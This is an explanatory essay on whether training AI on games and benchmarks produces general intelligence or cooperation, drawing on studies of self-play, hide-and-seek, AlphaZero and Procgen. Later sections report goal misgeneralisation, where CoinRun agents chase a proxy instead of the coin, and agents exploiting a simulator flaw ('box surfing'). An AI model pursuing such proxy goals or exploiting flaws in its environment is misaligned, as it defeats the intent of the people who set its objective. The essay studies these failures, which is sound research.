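# Does training AI to win games and benchmarks make it generally intelligent or cooperative?

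## What does training an AI to win mean, and what would count as general or cooperative?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have built game-playing programs since the field began. Games suited their work because the rules are clear and nobody disputes who won. Alan Turing proposed a design for a chess program in a 1952 paper, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, 4–1. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), experts had thought that standard of play was at least ten years away. Developers have since trained language models, the systems behind chatbots, in much the same way, using mathematics problems and programming tasks that a computer can mark.

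People hope that training AI to win will have two effects. They hope a system that learns to win at enough tasks will also become capable at tasks it wasn't trained on. They also hope agents that learn alongside other agents will learn to share work, keep agreements and follow common rules. Just as an excellent chess player can be a poor colleague, an AI system can improve in one of these respects without improving in the other.

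### Learning from a score

Noughts and crosses is simple enough to show the whole method. Suppose a program keeps a table of the positions it has met, a few thousand at most, with an estimate of how the game will end from each one. A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and every estimate starts at 0. On its turn, the program usually moves to the position with the highest estimate, but it sometimes moves at random in case a move it has rarely tried turns out better. When the game ends, the program shifts the estimate for each position it passed through a tenth of the way towards the result. After one win, a position's estimate rises from 0 to 0.1. If the next game through that position ends in a loss, the estimate drops to −0.01.

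This is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and an update rule makes those that earned more reward more likely. The program has to learn from the results of its games that the centre square is valuable. A loss lowers the value of a good opening move along with that of the blunder that lost the game, so only averaging over many games separates good moves from bad ones. Go has far too many positions for a table of values, so AlphaGo relied on neural networks, which estimate the value of a new position from its resemblance to others.

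Minimax, the classical way to play noughts and crosses, involves no learning. It searches ahead, assuming that both sides play perfectly. The teaching page *Tic-Tac-Toe* points out that minimax plays the same way against everyone, so it cannot exploit a weak opponent's mistakes. A program that learns can exploit them, but its play depends on which opponents it learned from.

Self-play is one way to supply an AI with opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it by an agent's interactions with copies or past versions of itself. Two copies start out equally weak and improve together, so each always has an opponent of about its own strength, and they can keep playing new games indefinitely. Whatever one copy wins, the other loses, so their average reward stays at exactly zero throughout training, and developers have to measure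 progress in other ways, such as matches against older versions.

In a common form of self-play, one copy of the agent stays frozen while the other adapts to it, and then they swap. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the learner can overfit to a single opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones, a well-known fault of self-play. Overfitting means learning features peculiar to the training tasks, so that performance falls when those features change. The usual remedy is to train against a pool of past versions, with the harder ones coming up more often. This widens the range of opponents, though all of them still come from the same training run.

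The +1, 0 or −1 in this example is a verifiable reward, meaning one that a program can compute. A few lines of code can check a board for three in a row. A program can also compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored solution, or run a piece of software against a set of tests, so the same method works for language models. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program marks them, and training makes text like that in the successful attempts more likely. Human judges could do the marking too, but Chollet (2019) notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that human review is expensive and subjective, and cannot be automated. Automatic marking covers only what the program checks, so a right answer reached by faulty reasoning gets full marks, and a noughts-and-crosses program gets +1 for a win even if nobody would want to play it again.

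### Training on a test, choosing by a test, and taking a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. With a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, for example, a developer can train a model directly on the problems by rewarding correct answers. Or the developer can train twenty versions of a model on other material, run them all on the benchmark and release the one that scores best. That version's score overstates its ability, even though it never trained on the 500 problems, because it came first partly through luck or a chance fit with these particular questions. To use the benchmark purely as a test, a developer has to make every decision about the model before running the benchmark.

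An engineer who studies a model's failures on a benchmark and then gathers training data to fix them is indirectly training on that benchmark. Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to a system but that its developers anticipated from situations that are new to the developers as well, which are a harder test. He thinks most collections of tasks fail to provide this harder test, however many tasks they contain, because everyone knows the tasks in advance and can practise for them.

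The obvious protection is to keep some tasks secret and out of training. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, built 100 small games modelled on popular titles from Apple's App Store and Steam, and published only 10 of them. This secrecy guards against training on the exact test games, but it does less to prevent training on similar games, which developers can make themselves after seeing the public ones.

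### Kinds of game

What an agent can learn about other agents depends on how far their interests agree. In a zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses, as when two people divide a fixed sum of money. In a team game, or game of common interest, everybody gains or loses together, as when two people carry a sofa down a staircase. Mixed-motive games lie between these. A buyer and a seller haggling over a used car both gain if the sale goes through, but each wants a different price, and they can lose the sale by pushing too hard.

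The type of game depends on the rewards rather than the board. Noughts and crosses is zero-sum if a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If a draw instead gives each player half a point, the game becomes mixed-motive, because two equal players do better by drawing than by trading wins and losses. Many popular video games combine two types, with common interest within each team and a zero-sum contest between teams.

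AI research has focused disproportionately on games of pure conflict. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) cite a catalogue of the 144 simplest games, in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes. In the overwhelming majority of these games, the players have at least some interest in common. Yet when they sorted papers by keyword, a method they acknowledge is rough, they found that about 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. They think the reason may be mathematical convenience, since two-player zero-sum games have well-defined best strategies with worst-case guarantees. They add that such games give "no opportunity for the agents to learn how to cooperate", which is nearly true by definition, because no outcome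 is better for both players than another.

### How far from the training

"It learned to play" can describe very different achievements, depending on where the test takes place.

| Distance | A test for an agent trained on noughts and crosses |
|---|---|
| The same game | Unfamiliar opponents or positions on the usual board |
| A changed version | A four-by-four board, or a rule that three in a row loses |
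| A new game | Draughts, or a card game with hidden hands |
| A task that is not a game | Planning a delivery route, or finding the fault in a contract |

Chollet's scale of generalisation has four levels, which help in interpreting results. The lowest is no generalisation, and his example is a program that plays noughts and crosses by listing every possibility. It never loses, but it does not generalise because nothing on the board can be new to it. The next level, local generalisation, covers new examples of a familiar kind. He includes here even agents that can handle video game levels they have never seen, if the same program generated both the practice and test levels. Broad generalisation would cover situations that the developers could not have foreseen across a whole field of activity, such as a household robot entering a random kitchen and making coffee. Extreme generalisation extends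 to wholly new tasks that have only an abstract likeness to anything met before, and in 2019 the only examples he knew of were living things.

Some tests let an agent practise on the new task and others measure its first attempt, so an agent can pass one kind and fail the other. A good score on a task far from those it trained on also does not by itself show transfer, which is improvement on untrained tasks *caused by* training on others. A language model that has played a great deal of chess and also solves logic puzzles may have solved them just as well before the chess. To find out, researchers need to compare the model with an otherwise identical one that had no chess training.

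### Two definitions of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed several dozen earlier definitions and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is anything that takes in an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, so a game, a puzzle and an exam all qualify. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

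Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent is π, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. This weighting expresses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

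Deep Blue does badly by this measure because it collects a high reward in one rather complex environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only records which action led to reward after each observation. They say that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers intervened.

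The formula is better as a standard than as a test, because nobody can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths.

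Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill by adding training data, without improving its ability to handle novelty. His example is a table that stores situations with the right response to each, and answers any new situation with the response stored for the nearest old one. Given unlimited data, he says, such a table could master any video game but would be no better at handling novelty. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across some range of tasks, after allowing for the system's built-in knowledge, how much it practiced and how far the test departs from the practice. On this view, the candidate for intelligence is the training process that produced a game-playing network, not the finished network.

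The two definitions agree about Deep Blue but would rank some other agents differently. Suppose an agent's builders take a vast number of the simplest environments, run centuries of simulated practice in each, and store a strategy for every one. They add a routine that recognises each environment from its opening signals, and after that the agent learns nothing more. It can score very well by Legg and Hutter's formula, because simple environments carry the most weight and a large enough library leaves little of the total uncovered. A quick learner that started from nothing would score lower because it would lose reward while it explored. By Chollet's definition the quick learner is more intelligent, since the first agent's skill comes from extensive prior practice and it will never acquire any more. Legg and Hutter's own commentary is closer to Chollet's view than their formula is. They attribute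 dealing with a hard problem immediately to experience rather than intelligence, but the formula doesn't lower an agent's score for experience gained beforehand.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) draws the same contrast using schoolchildren, noting that people tend to call the fast learners gifted, rather than the "walking encyclopedias". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes both definitions, warning that those based on performance can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, and that Chollet's approach, which he turned into a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, may measure only skill at that sort of puzzle. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful. Both definitions are needed to judge what game training achieves, because breadth of performance and speed of learning are different things that it might improve.

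### What cooperation takes

Dafoe and colleagues divide the ability to cooperate into four parts, which they illustrate with self-driving cars. *Understanding* means taking account of what others want, believe and will do, as when a car allows for a pedestrian who is looking at a phone and has not noticed it. *Communication* includes reading a police officer's wave or warning the cars behind about debris on the road. *Commitment* is the ability to make promises that others can rely on. A driver may open a gap for a car that wants to cross several lanes, but only if the driver can trust that car to keep moving rather than stay in the gap. *Institutions* are the shared rules, roles and sanctions that organise dealings within a group, from driving on one side of the road to congestion charges. The first three are mainly abilities of individual agents, while institutions belong to a population.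 To take part in them, each member needs normative competence, the ability to work out what a community permits and punishes and to act accordingly.

How many of the four an agent needs depends on the kind of game. In the Stag Hunt, a standard example from game theory, two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but one might go after it and find that the other hasn't turned up. Talking solves this, because a hunter who says he will hunt the stag, and expects to be believed, has every reason to do it. Understanding and communication are therefore enough when agents only need to coordinate on a shared goal.

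Suppose two traders have agreed to exchange goods by post. Each would save money by sending an empty box, whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had kept the bargain. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. A binding promise to send the goods if and only if the other does would help, as would repeated dealings, a reputation to lose or a court. Better understanding and more talk would not help, as Dafoe and colleagues stress, because the traders already know everything relevant about their situation. An agent trained only in team games may be excellent at reading its partners and signalling to them without ever having faced a situation in which it would gain by breaking its word.

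All four are abilities, and an agent can use them solely for its own benefit. Dafoe and colleagues take agents' preferences as given and leave the question of what an AI system ought to want to other research. They also caution that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude outsiders and is closely related to skill at coercion. Firms that fix prices, for example, understand one another, communicate, keep their commitments and punish members who undercut the agreed price, all at their customers' expense.

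## Why expect competition to produce general intelligence?

An AI system learns nothing more from a puzzle once it has solved it, so someone has to write a harder one. If it competes against an opponent that is also learning, the challenge grows as the opponent improves, without anyone having to design a new task. Some researchers have therefore concluded that competition could bring AI systems much closer to general intelligence, and perhaps produce it.

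In an email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever called self-play "magical" because agents of any ability, put together, give one another exactly the right level of challenge, as children do in a group. Each agent can meet the challenge only by outsmarting others that are trying to do the same, so he expected the agents to become more and more intelligent "without bound".

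The argument rests on three claims. The first is that an opponent that learns always poses a problem of about the right difficulty. The second is that winning a game with simple rules can require complex strategies, so designers need not build in the complexity themselves. The email states both explicitly. The third is that skills learned by beating opponents are useful elsewhere. Otherwise, an agent could improve forever at one game and never become more general. Sutskever only hinted at the third claim, with the example of simulated robots that would become dexterous by wrestling.

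*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the first two claims with a one-player version of Go. The player places black stones on an empty board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to run stones all along the edge. Once a learner finds this solution, it has nothing left to discover. If a second player places white stones, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

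Each player's improvement changes what the others have to do, which gives them something new to learn. Leibo and colleagues, all at DeepMind, call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. They hoped autocurricula would solve what they call the "problem problem", the labour of designing enough interesting environments for AI systems to learn in. They point out that life on Earth had no designer and got its variety from species adapting to one another. Early photosynthesising organisms, for example, filled the air with the oxygen that later animals needed.

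### Wrestling robots

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki, Sutskever and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea with simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants". They competed at sumo wrestling, penalty kicks and two kinds of race in which the runners could block each other. A sumo wrestler gained 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for a defeat or a draw, so holding out for a draw was no better than losing.

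The agents learned to duck, tackle, kick and brace themselves, although they were not directly rewarded for any of these. One wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring.

Bansal and colleagues first rewarded their humanoids for basic skills such as standing and moving, then phased those rewards out over roughly the first 10–15% of training. They did this because when neither humanoid can stand, neither is likely to win by anything it does, so the result gives them almost nothing to learn from. Sumo wrestlers that kept the extra rewards throughout training learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and they lost to those that had gone on to train with a reward for winning alone. So competition did produce much of the skill, but only after the designers had brought the agents to a level where they could compete.

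The researchers tested whether the skill was useful outside the ring by removing a sumo humanoid's opponent and exposing the humanoid to gusts of simulated wind, which it had never encountered. They compared it with a humanoid that had learned to walk without an opponent. Each trial lasted at most 500 time steps, with no wind for the first 50. In the weakest wind, the sumo humanoid stayed up for an average of 372 steps and the walker for 179. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95.

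OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Competitive Self Play*, claimed that the walkers "would fall over immediately". The paper's figures show a smaller difference, especially in strong wind. Competition probably doesn't explain the whole difference either. The wrestler had learned to hold its ground while being shoved, which is most of what the wind test requires, whereas the walker had learned to move forward. An agent trained alone to stand still under random shoves would have made a better comparison. The experiment does show modest transfer, from resisting one kind of push to resisting another.

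Bansal and colleagues' agents also overfitted to their opponents. After very long training, an agent could beat its usual opponent but do badly against one from a separate training run. Win rates swung as each side adjusted to the other's latest behavior.

The choice of training opponent made a large difference. Four humanoid wrestlers trained against opponents drawn from different stretches of training and then fought one another. The one that had always faced the newest version won 25% of its bouts on average, while the one that had faced versions from the more recent half of training won 63%. Very early versions were little use to the humanoid because they fell over by themselves. For the ant, which is stable even when it moves at random, opponents from the whole of training worked best. Training three agents together as a pool, so that each met several styles of play, helped the humanoid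 but made little difference to the ant, probably because separately trained ants all fought in much the same way.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a larger world with walls, and with boxes and ramps that the agents could push or lock in place. At every step, each hider scored +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the reverse, and neither side earned anything for touching a box or ramp. For the first 40% of each game, nobody scored and the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

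At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking them. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to push a ramp against a shelter and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there.

The researchers expected the progression to end there. But after around 380 million games, the seekers began moving a box next to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground. After 458 million games, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the hiders learned to lock every box before building.

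It's an impressive demonstration that a simple score and a learning opponent can lead to strategies nobody asked for. Baker and colleagues then tested whether playing hide-and-seek helped agents with other tasks, which makes their paper more informative than most demonstrations of this kind. They wrote five new tasks using the same objects and controls, then trained and compared three kinds of agent on them: those that had played hide-and-seek, those starting from scratch, and those previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, a standard way to encourage exploration.

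| New task | Effect of having played hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Find the right order in which to lock four boxes | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Watch boxes move out of sight and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploration-trained agents |
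| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, reached a little more slowly |

The shelter result counts most against the idea that competition produces general intelligence. The hiders had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games, but this gave them no advantage when they had to build one around a cylinder. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too tied to the original game to be reused. Where hide-and-seek did help, they think the agents were reusing ways of perceiving the scene rather than skills they had learned for acting in it.

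They also tested agents saved at each of the six stages. If the arms race was building general ability, later agents should have done better. They did on the lock-and-return task, where the final agents scored 20% higher than those from the first stage. The stage made little difference on the two building tasks, and agents that had never used a tool did about as well as the expert fort-builders. The earliest agents were very good at counting hidden boxes, but later ones lost the ability. More rounds of competition made the agents better at hide-and-seek but not reliably better at the other tasks.

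Igor Mordatch, who worked on the project, told Quanta Magazine that it was hard to imagine an agent trained on Go or the video game Dota "jumping out of the game" to solve real-world tasks. He thought hide-and-seek was different because its agents were free to find their own tools. The transfer tasks give that view little support, though there were only five, and the researchers did just three training runs for most of them.

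### Where the challenges run out

A well-matched opponent can also fail to teach a learner anything new. If a program always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, a learner that trains against it will settle on paper. The next learner, facing paper, will settle on scissors, and the one after that will return to rock. Each learner beats its predecessor, but the fourth player is no better than the first. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an autocurriculum can cycle this way. It can also happen in larger games when agents forget how to beat old strategies, which then start to win again.

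In rock-paper-scissors, training against a varied pool of past opponents stops the learner from cycling through the same strategies, but then learning stops too. Against equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, every choice is equally likely to win, lose or draw, so the learner is already playing as well as it can and no change of strategy helps. Similarly, two noughts-and-crosses programs that never make a mistake will draw every game and have nothing left to learn, even though they are perfectly matched.

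Any game with a limited number of positions has a best way to play, beyond which improvement is impossible, so Sutskever's "without bound" can't be right for such a game. The limit may be so distant that it hardly matters in practice. Leibo and colleagues think self-play keeps producing new ideas in chess and Go, and note that an agent can drop an old strategy without cycling back to it. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, rediscovered several standard human corner sequences and later dropped some for variations it apparently found stronger.

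The rules and environment of a game determine what agents can learn from it, however good their opponents are. Agents that compete at Go may keep improving for a very long time, but only at Go. *Neural MMO* (2019), which introduced a game world for large numbers of competing agents, calls competition "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself". The environment matters in nature too, where creatures compete in both jungles and deserts but jungles produce more species.

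When Baker and colleagues removed the walls from hide-and-seek and put one agent on each side, only two stages of strategy appeared, and the hiders just ran away or carried boxes as shields. With randomly placed walls, one agent a side was enough to produce all six stages of the full game. Similarly, in Bansal and colleagues' penalty-kick game, a kicker that always found the ball in the same place learned to kick it only from there. Starting with lots of variation made the task too hard to learn, so they increased it gradually. Even in the full game of hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues doubted that agents would get past the six stages, because its world contained no more strategies to find.

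One response is to make the world richer or keep changing it. Some later projects have done this by generating very large numbers of games, and others have moved self-play into language, where there is more to compete about.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that new challenges can also arise within groups, rather than between rivals. Suppose a fishing village is overfishing and agrees to punish anyone who takes too much. Someone now has to watch the boats, and everyone would rather someone else did it. If the village hires guards, it has to make sure they are honest. Each solution brings a new social dilemma, so a society may never run out of them. Leibo and colleagues also think humans escaped the circling seen in other autocurricula because our long cultural memory preserves old discoveries while people add new ones. This is a theory about evolution, and they leave open whether anyone could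 reproduce such a process in a computer. They also ask whether autocurricula alone will generate enough variety, and answer "Perhaps not".

### Is reward enough?

If the world matters more than the opponent, competition may not be essential. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that an agent pursuing almost any reward in a sufficiently rich world will need the whole range of abilities that people call intelligence. That world may include other agents, but they don't have to be rivals or copies of the learner.

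"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel that wants only to avoid hunger. To succeed, it must recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about where they are. A more extreme example is an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. Sorting and carrying pebbles would be enough to begin with, but to collect as many as possible the agent might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery or set up a company. On this view, the choice of reward hardly matters, because maximising almost any reward in a complex world requires many abilities.

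Silver and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They also conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in complex environments will, in practice, develop general intelligence. One could accept the hypothesis and reject the conjecture. For example, the best possible pebble collector might run a company to gather more pebbles, but no training method might ever produce an agent that does more than pick up pebbles from the nearest beach.

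Silver and colleagues' main evidence for the conjecture is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by self-play. Earlier Go researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned them all together, with the result of the game as its only reward. The same method produced a different set of skills in chess. This is good evidence that a single reward can produce many abilities within a game, and that the training method is general. It isn't evidence that the trained agents are general, because the agent that played chess did not draw on anything learned from Go. Silver and colleagues concede that their examples are far narrower than the environments animals face, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

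TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) dismisses the thesis of Silver and colleagues' paper as "so vague as to be almost meaningless", and complains that the paper repeats that reward is enough instead of giving specific evidence. This criticism has some merit. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that succeeds in maximising reward. If high reward in some environment requires language, then any agent that gets high reward there must have language, but this follows from the definitions and doesn't help predict what training will produce. McGill University's course slides describe the paper as a thought experiment. That seems a fair description of the hypothesis, but the conjecture is a prediction and needs more support than a thought experiment can give.

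Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains knowledge, perception, language, imitation and most of the other abilities on Silver and colleagues' list. He compares their view to *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person in economics who only maximises gain, and to radical behaviourism, which explained behaviour through rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues had anticipated the comparison to behaviourism and argued that a reinforcement learning agent, unlike the subject of behaviourist theory, can build and use an internal state, such as a memory or a model of its surroundings.

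Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to combining everything an agent should care about into a single number, and favour keeping several rewards separate. For example, a designer might want a delivery robot to be both fast and safe. With one number, the designer has to decide in advance how many minutes saved are worth a given risk of hitting someone, and the robot learns only the total. Separate rewards would let it learn about speed and safety individually and adjust if the priorities changed. Silver and colleagues maintain that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of goals, but the designer would still have to get the weights right beforehand.

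### What would count as evidence

A failed experiment would be unlikely to change the minds of people who accept "Reward is enough". Silver and colleagues allow that learning will fail in some artificial environments, so supporters can blame a poor result on the environment or on a weak learning algorithm. A success would be easier to recognise. An agent with one simple reward in a varied world would have to develop abilities, such as language or long-term planning, that its designers had neither built in nor rewarded directly. The TechTalks critics complained about missing evidence, so they ought to take such a result seriously, particularly if someone had predicted which abilities would appear. It might not satisfy Vamplew and colleagues, who would also want to see the agent cope when two of its goals conflict.

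The two sides may still disagree about where to test the agent. Baker and colleagues tested theirs on separate tasks and compared it with agents that lacked the same experience. Silver and colleagues describe generalisation as coping with new situations within one continuous life, as when a fruit-eating animal comes across an unfamiliar tree. In a world as varied as the real one, these tests would largely overlap, because almost any test task might come up in the course of a life. In a small world, an agent can handle everything it meets and still fail at tasks outside that world. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, raised the same issue about hide-and-seek in Quanta Magazine, asking whether such work was meant to copy the way evolution fits a creature to one niche or the way humans and other higher animals solve unfamiliar problems.

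## How far does skill at a single game extend?

AlphaZero plays chess, shogi and Go better than any human, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network can play only its own game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used the same algorithm, network design and settings for all three. They adjusted only the random noise that made the program explore, scaling it to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

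### One method, three networks

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move in training, the program ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, favouring moves that the network rated highly and moves it had rarely tried. It then picked a move in proportion to how often the simulations had chosen it. Once the game was over, the training procedure adjusted the network to reduce this quantity:

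l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and v is the network's estimate of it, so the first term shrinks as the estimates improve. For each move a, π(a) is the share of simulations that chose it and p(a) is the probability the network gave it before the search. The second term shrinks as p gets closer to π. The last term penalizes large values of θ, the network's adjustable numbers. As p improves, the next search spends fewer simulations on bad moves and produces a better target for the network to match.

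Nothing in the formula refers to pawns or stones. In a 100-game match, the chess network won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a champion chess program. Stockfish's developers had given it handcrafted rules for judging positions, a book of openings and tables of solved endgames. The shogi network won 90 games and lost 8 against Elmo, a champion shogi program. Plaat describes the history of game programs as progress from narrow AI towards "somewhat more general intelligence", which is a fair description of the methods.

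People still had to set up the system for each game. The chess network receives 119 grids of 8×8 squares, which show where each type of piece stood in the last eight positions and record details such as the right to castle. It has 4,672 outputs, one for each way a piece might move from each square. The Go network receives 17 grids of 19×19 and has 362 outputs, so a Go position would not fit into the chess network. The programmers also supplied the full rules, which the search needed to work out where each move would lead.

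This preparation probably contributed little strategy. Silver and colleagues tried other ways of representing positions and moves, and training worked well with many of them. But each network started from random values and had to learn its own game. Training lasted 44 million games for chess and 24 million for shogi.

VentureBeat reported in 2022 that even slight changes to a game make an expert program play worse. The article cites no experiment for this, but researchers have measured the effect in simpler games.

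### What the reward leaves open

Training corrects a network only in situations that come up. AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go, which at perhaps 200 moves each contained about four billion positions, out of roughly 10^172 possible. In all other positions, the network's output depends on how it generalizes from the ones it trained on. In self-play, the training positions are those that arise when the network plays against itself, so if it never tries a certain plan, training does little to correct its mistakes about that plan.

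A second problem arises even in familiar situations. Suppose the exit in a maze game is always a green door in the north wall. An agent that heads for anything green and an agent that heads north will earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either rule. If someone then moves the green door to the south wall, the agent that heads north will fail.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to learn whichever rule is easier, either because it relies on a simpler feature or gives more frequent signs of progress than the reward. They compare this with evolution, which selects for having descendants but has produced people who mostly care about things such as food and love.

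### How many levels does an agent need?

CoinRun is a simple video game that OpenAI researchers designed to measure overfitting. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, avoiding obstacles that kill it on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they like and hold some out of training. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, giving each agent the same total amount of play. They then tested the agents on new levels from the same generator, with no chance to practise. These are the results for the larger of their two main networks, averaged over five runs:

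| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 99% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 98% |

An agent trained on 100 levels of a game performed almost perfectly on them but failed a third of the time on new ones. Random mazes look simpler, but agents needed far more training examples to do well on new ones. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes.

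Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the work to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They trained a separate agent for each game and found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the training levels. In another experiment, agents played the same levels in the same order, moving on when they completed a level and starting again when they failed, much as in the older Atari games long used as a benchmark. In most of the games, agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled in other levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

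These results are old, and the level counts depend on the agent and how it is trained. Larger networks coped better with new levels in both studies, and so did agents trained with some randomness in their actions. But on Chollet's scale, even success on the new levels counts only as local generalisation.

### Moving the coin

In CoinRun the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, so "go right" works as well as "get the coin". Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels, then moved the coin. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. An agent that falls into a pit has failed in a different and usually less worrying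 way, because its incompetence limits the harm it can do.

A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), gives figures for the effect. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. A character running to the right often bumps into the coin by accident. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

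"Go right" is only a guess about what the agent had learned. It might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

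The substitute also does not have to match the reward perfectly. In another of their games, agents collected keys and earned a reward for each chest they opened with one. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training, so finding keys was the hard part. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents took detours to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half of the keys were now useless.

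In the coin example, more varied training largely fixes the fault. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the original failure, found that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

But the agents that ran past the coin had trained on a huge variety of levels. Platforms, enemies and hazards changed from level to level, and only the coin stayed in the same place. Variety helps when it separates the reward from whatever the agent might mistake for it, so a designer has to anticipate the mistake or vary the levels so much that anticipating it hardly matters. A little variety may not be enough. In a maze game where agents had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues gradually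 enlarged the corner in which the cheese could appear. The agents kept relying on its location until the area was quite large.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go seems a better test of what varied experience can do, because a self-play program always faces an opponent trained to exploit its mistakes. An idealised form of self-play provably approaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and far surpassed the best human players.

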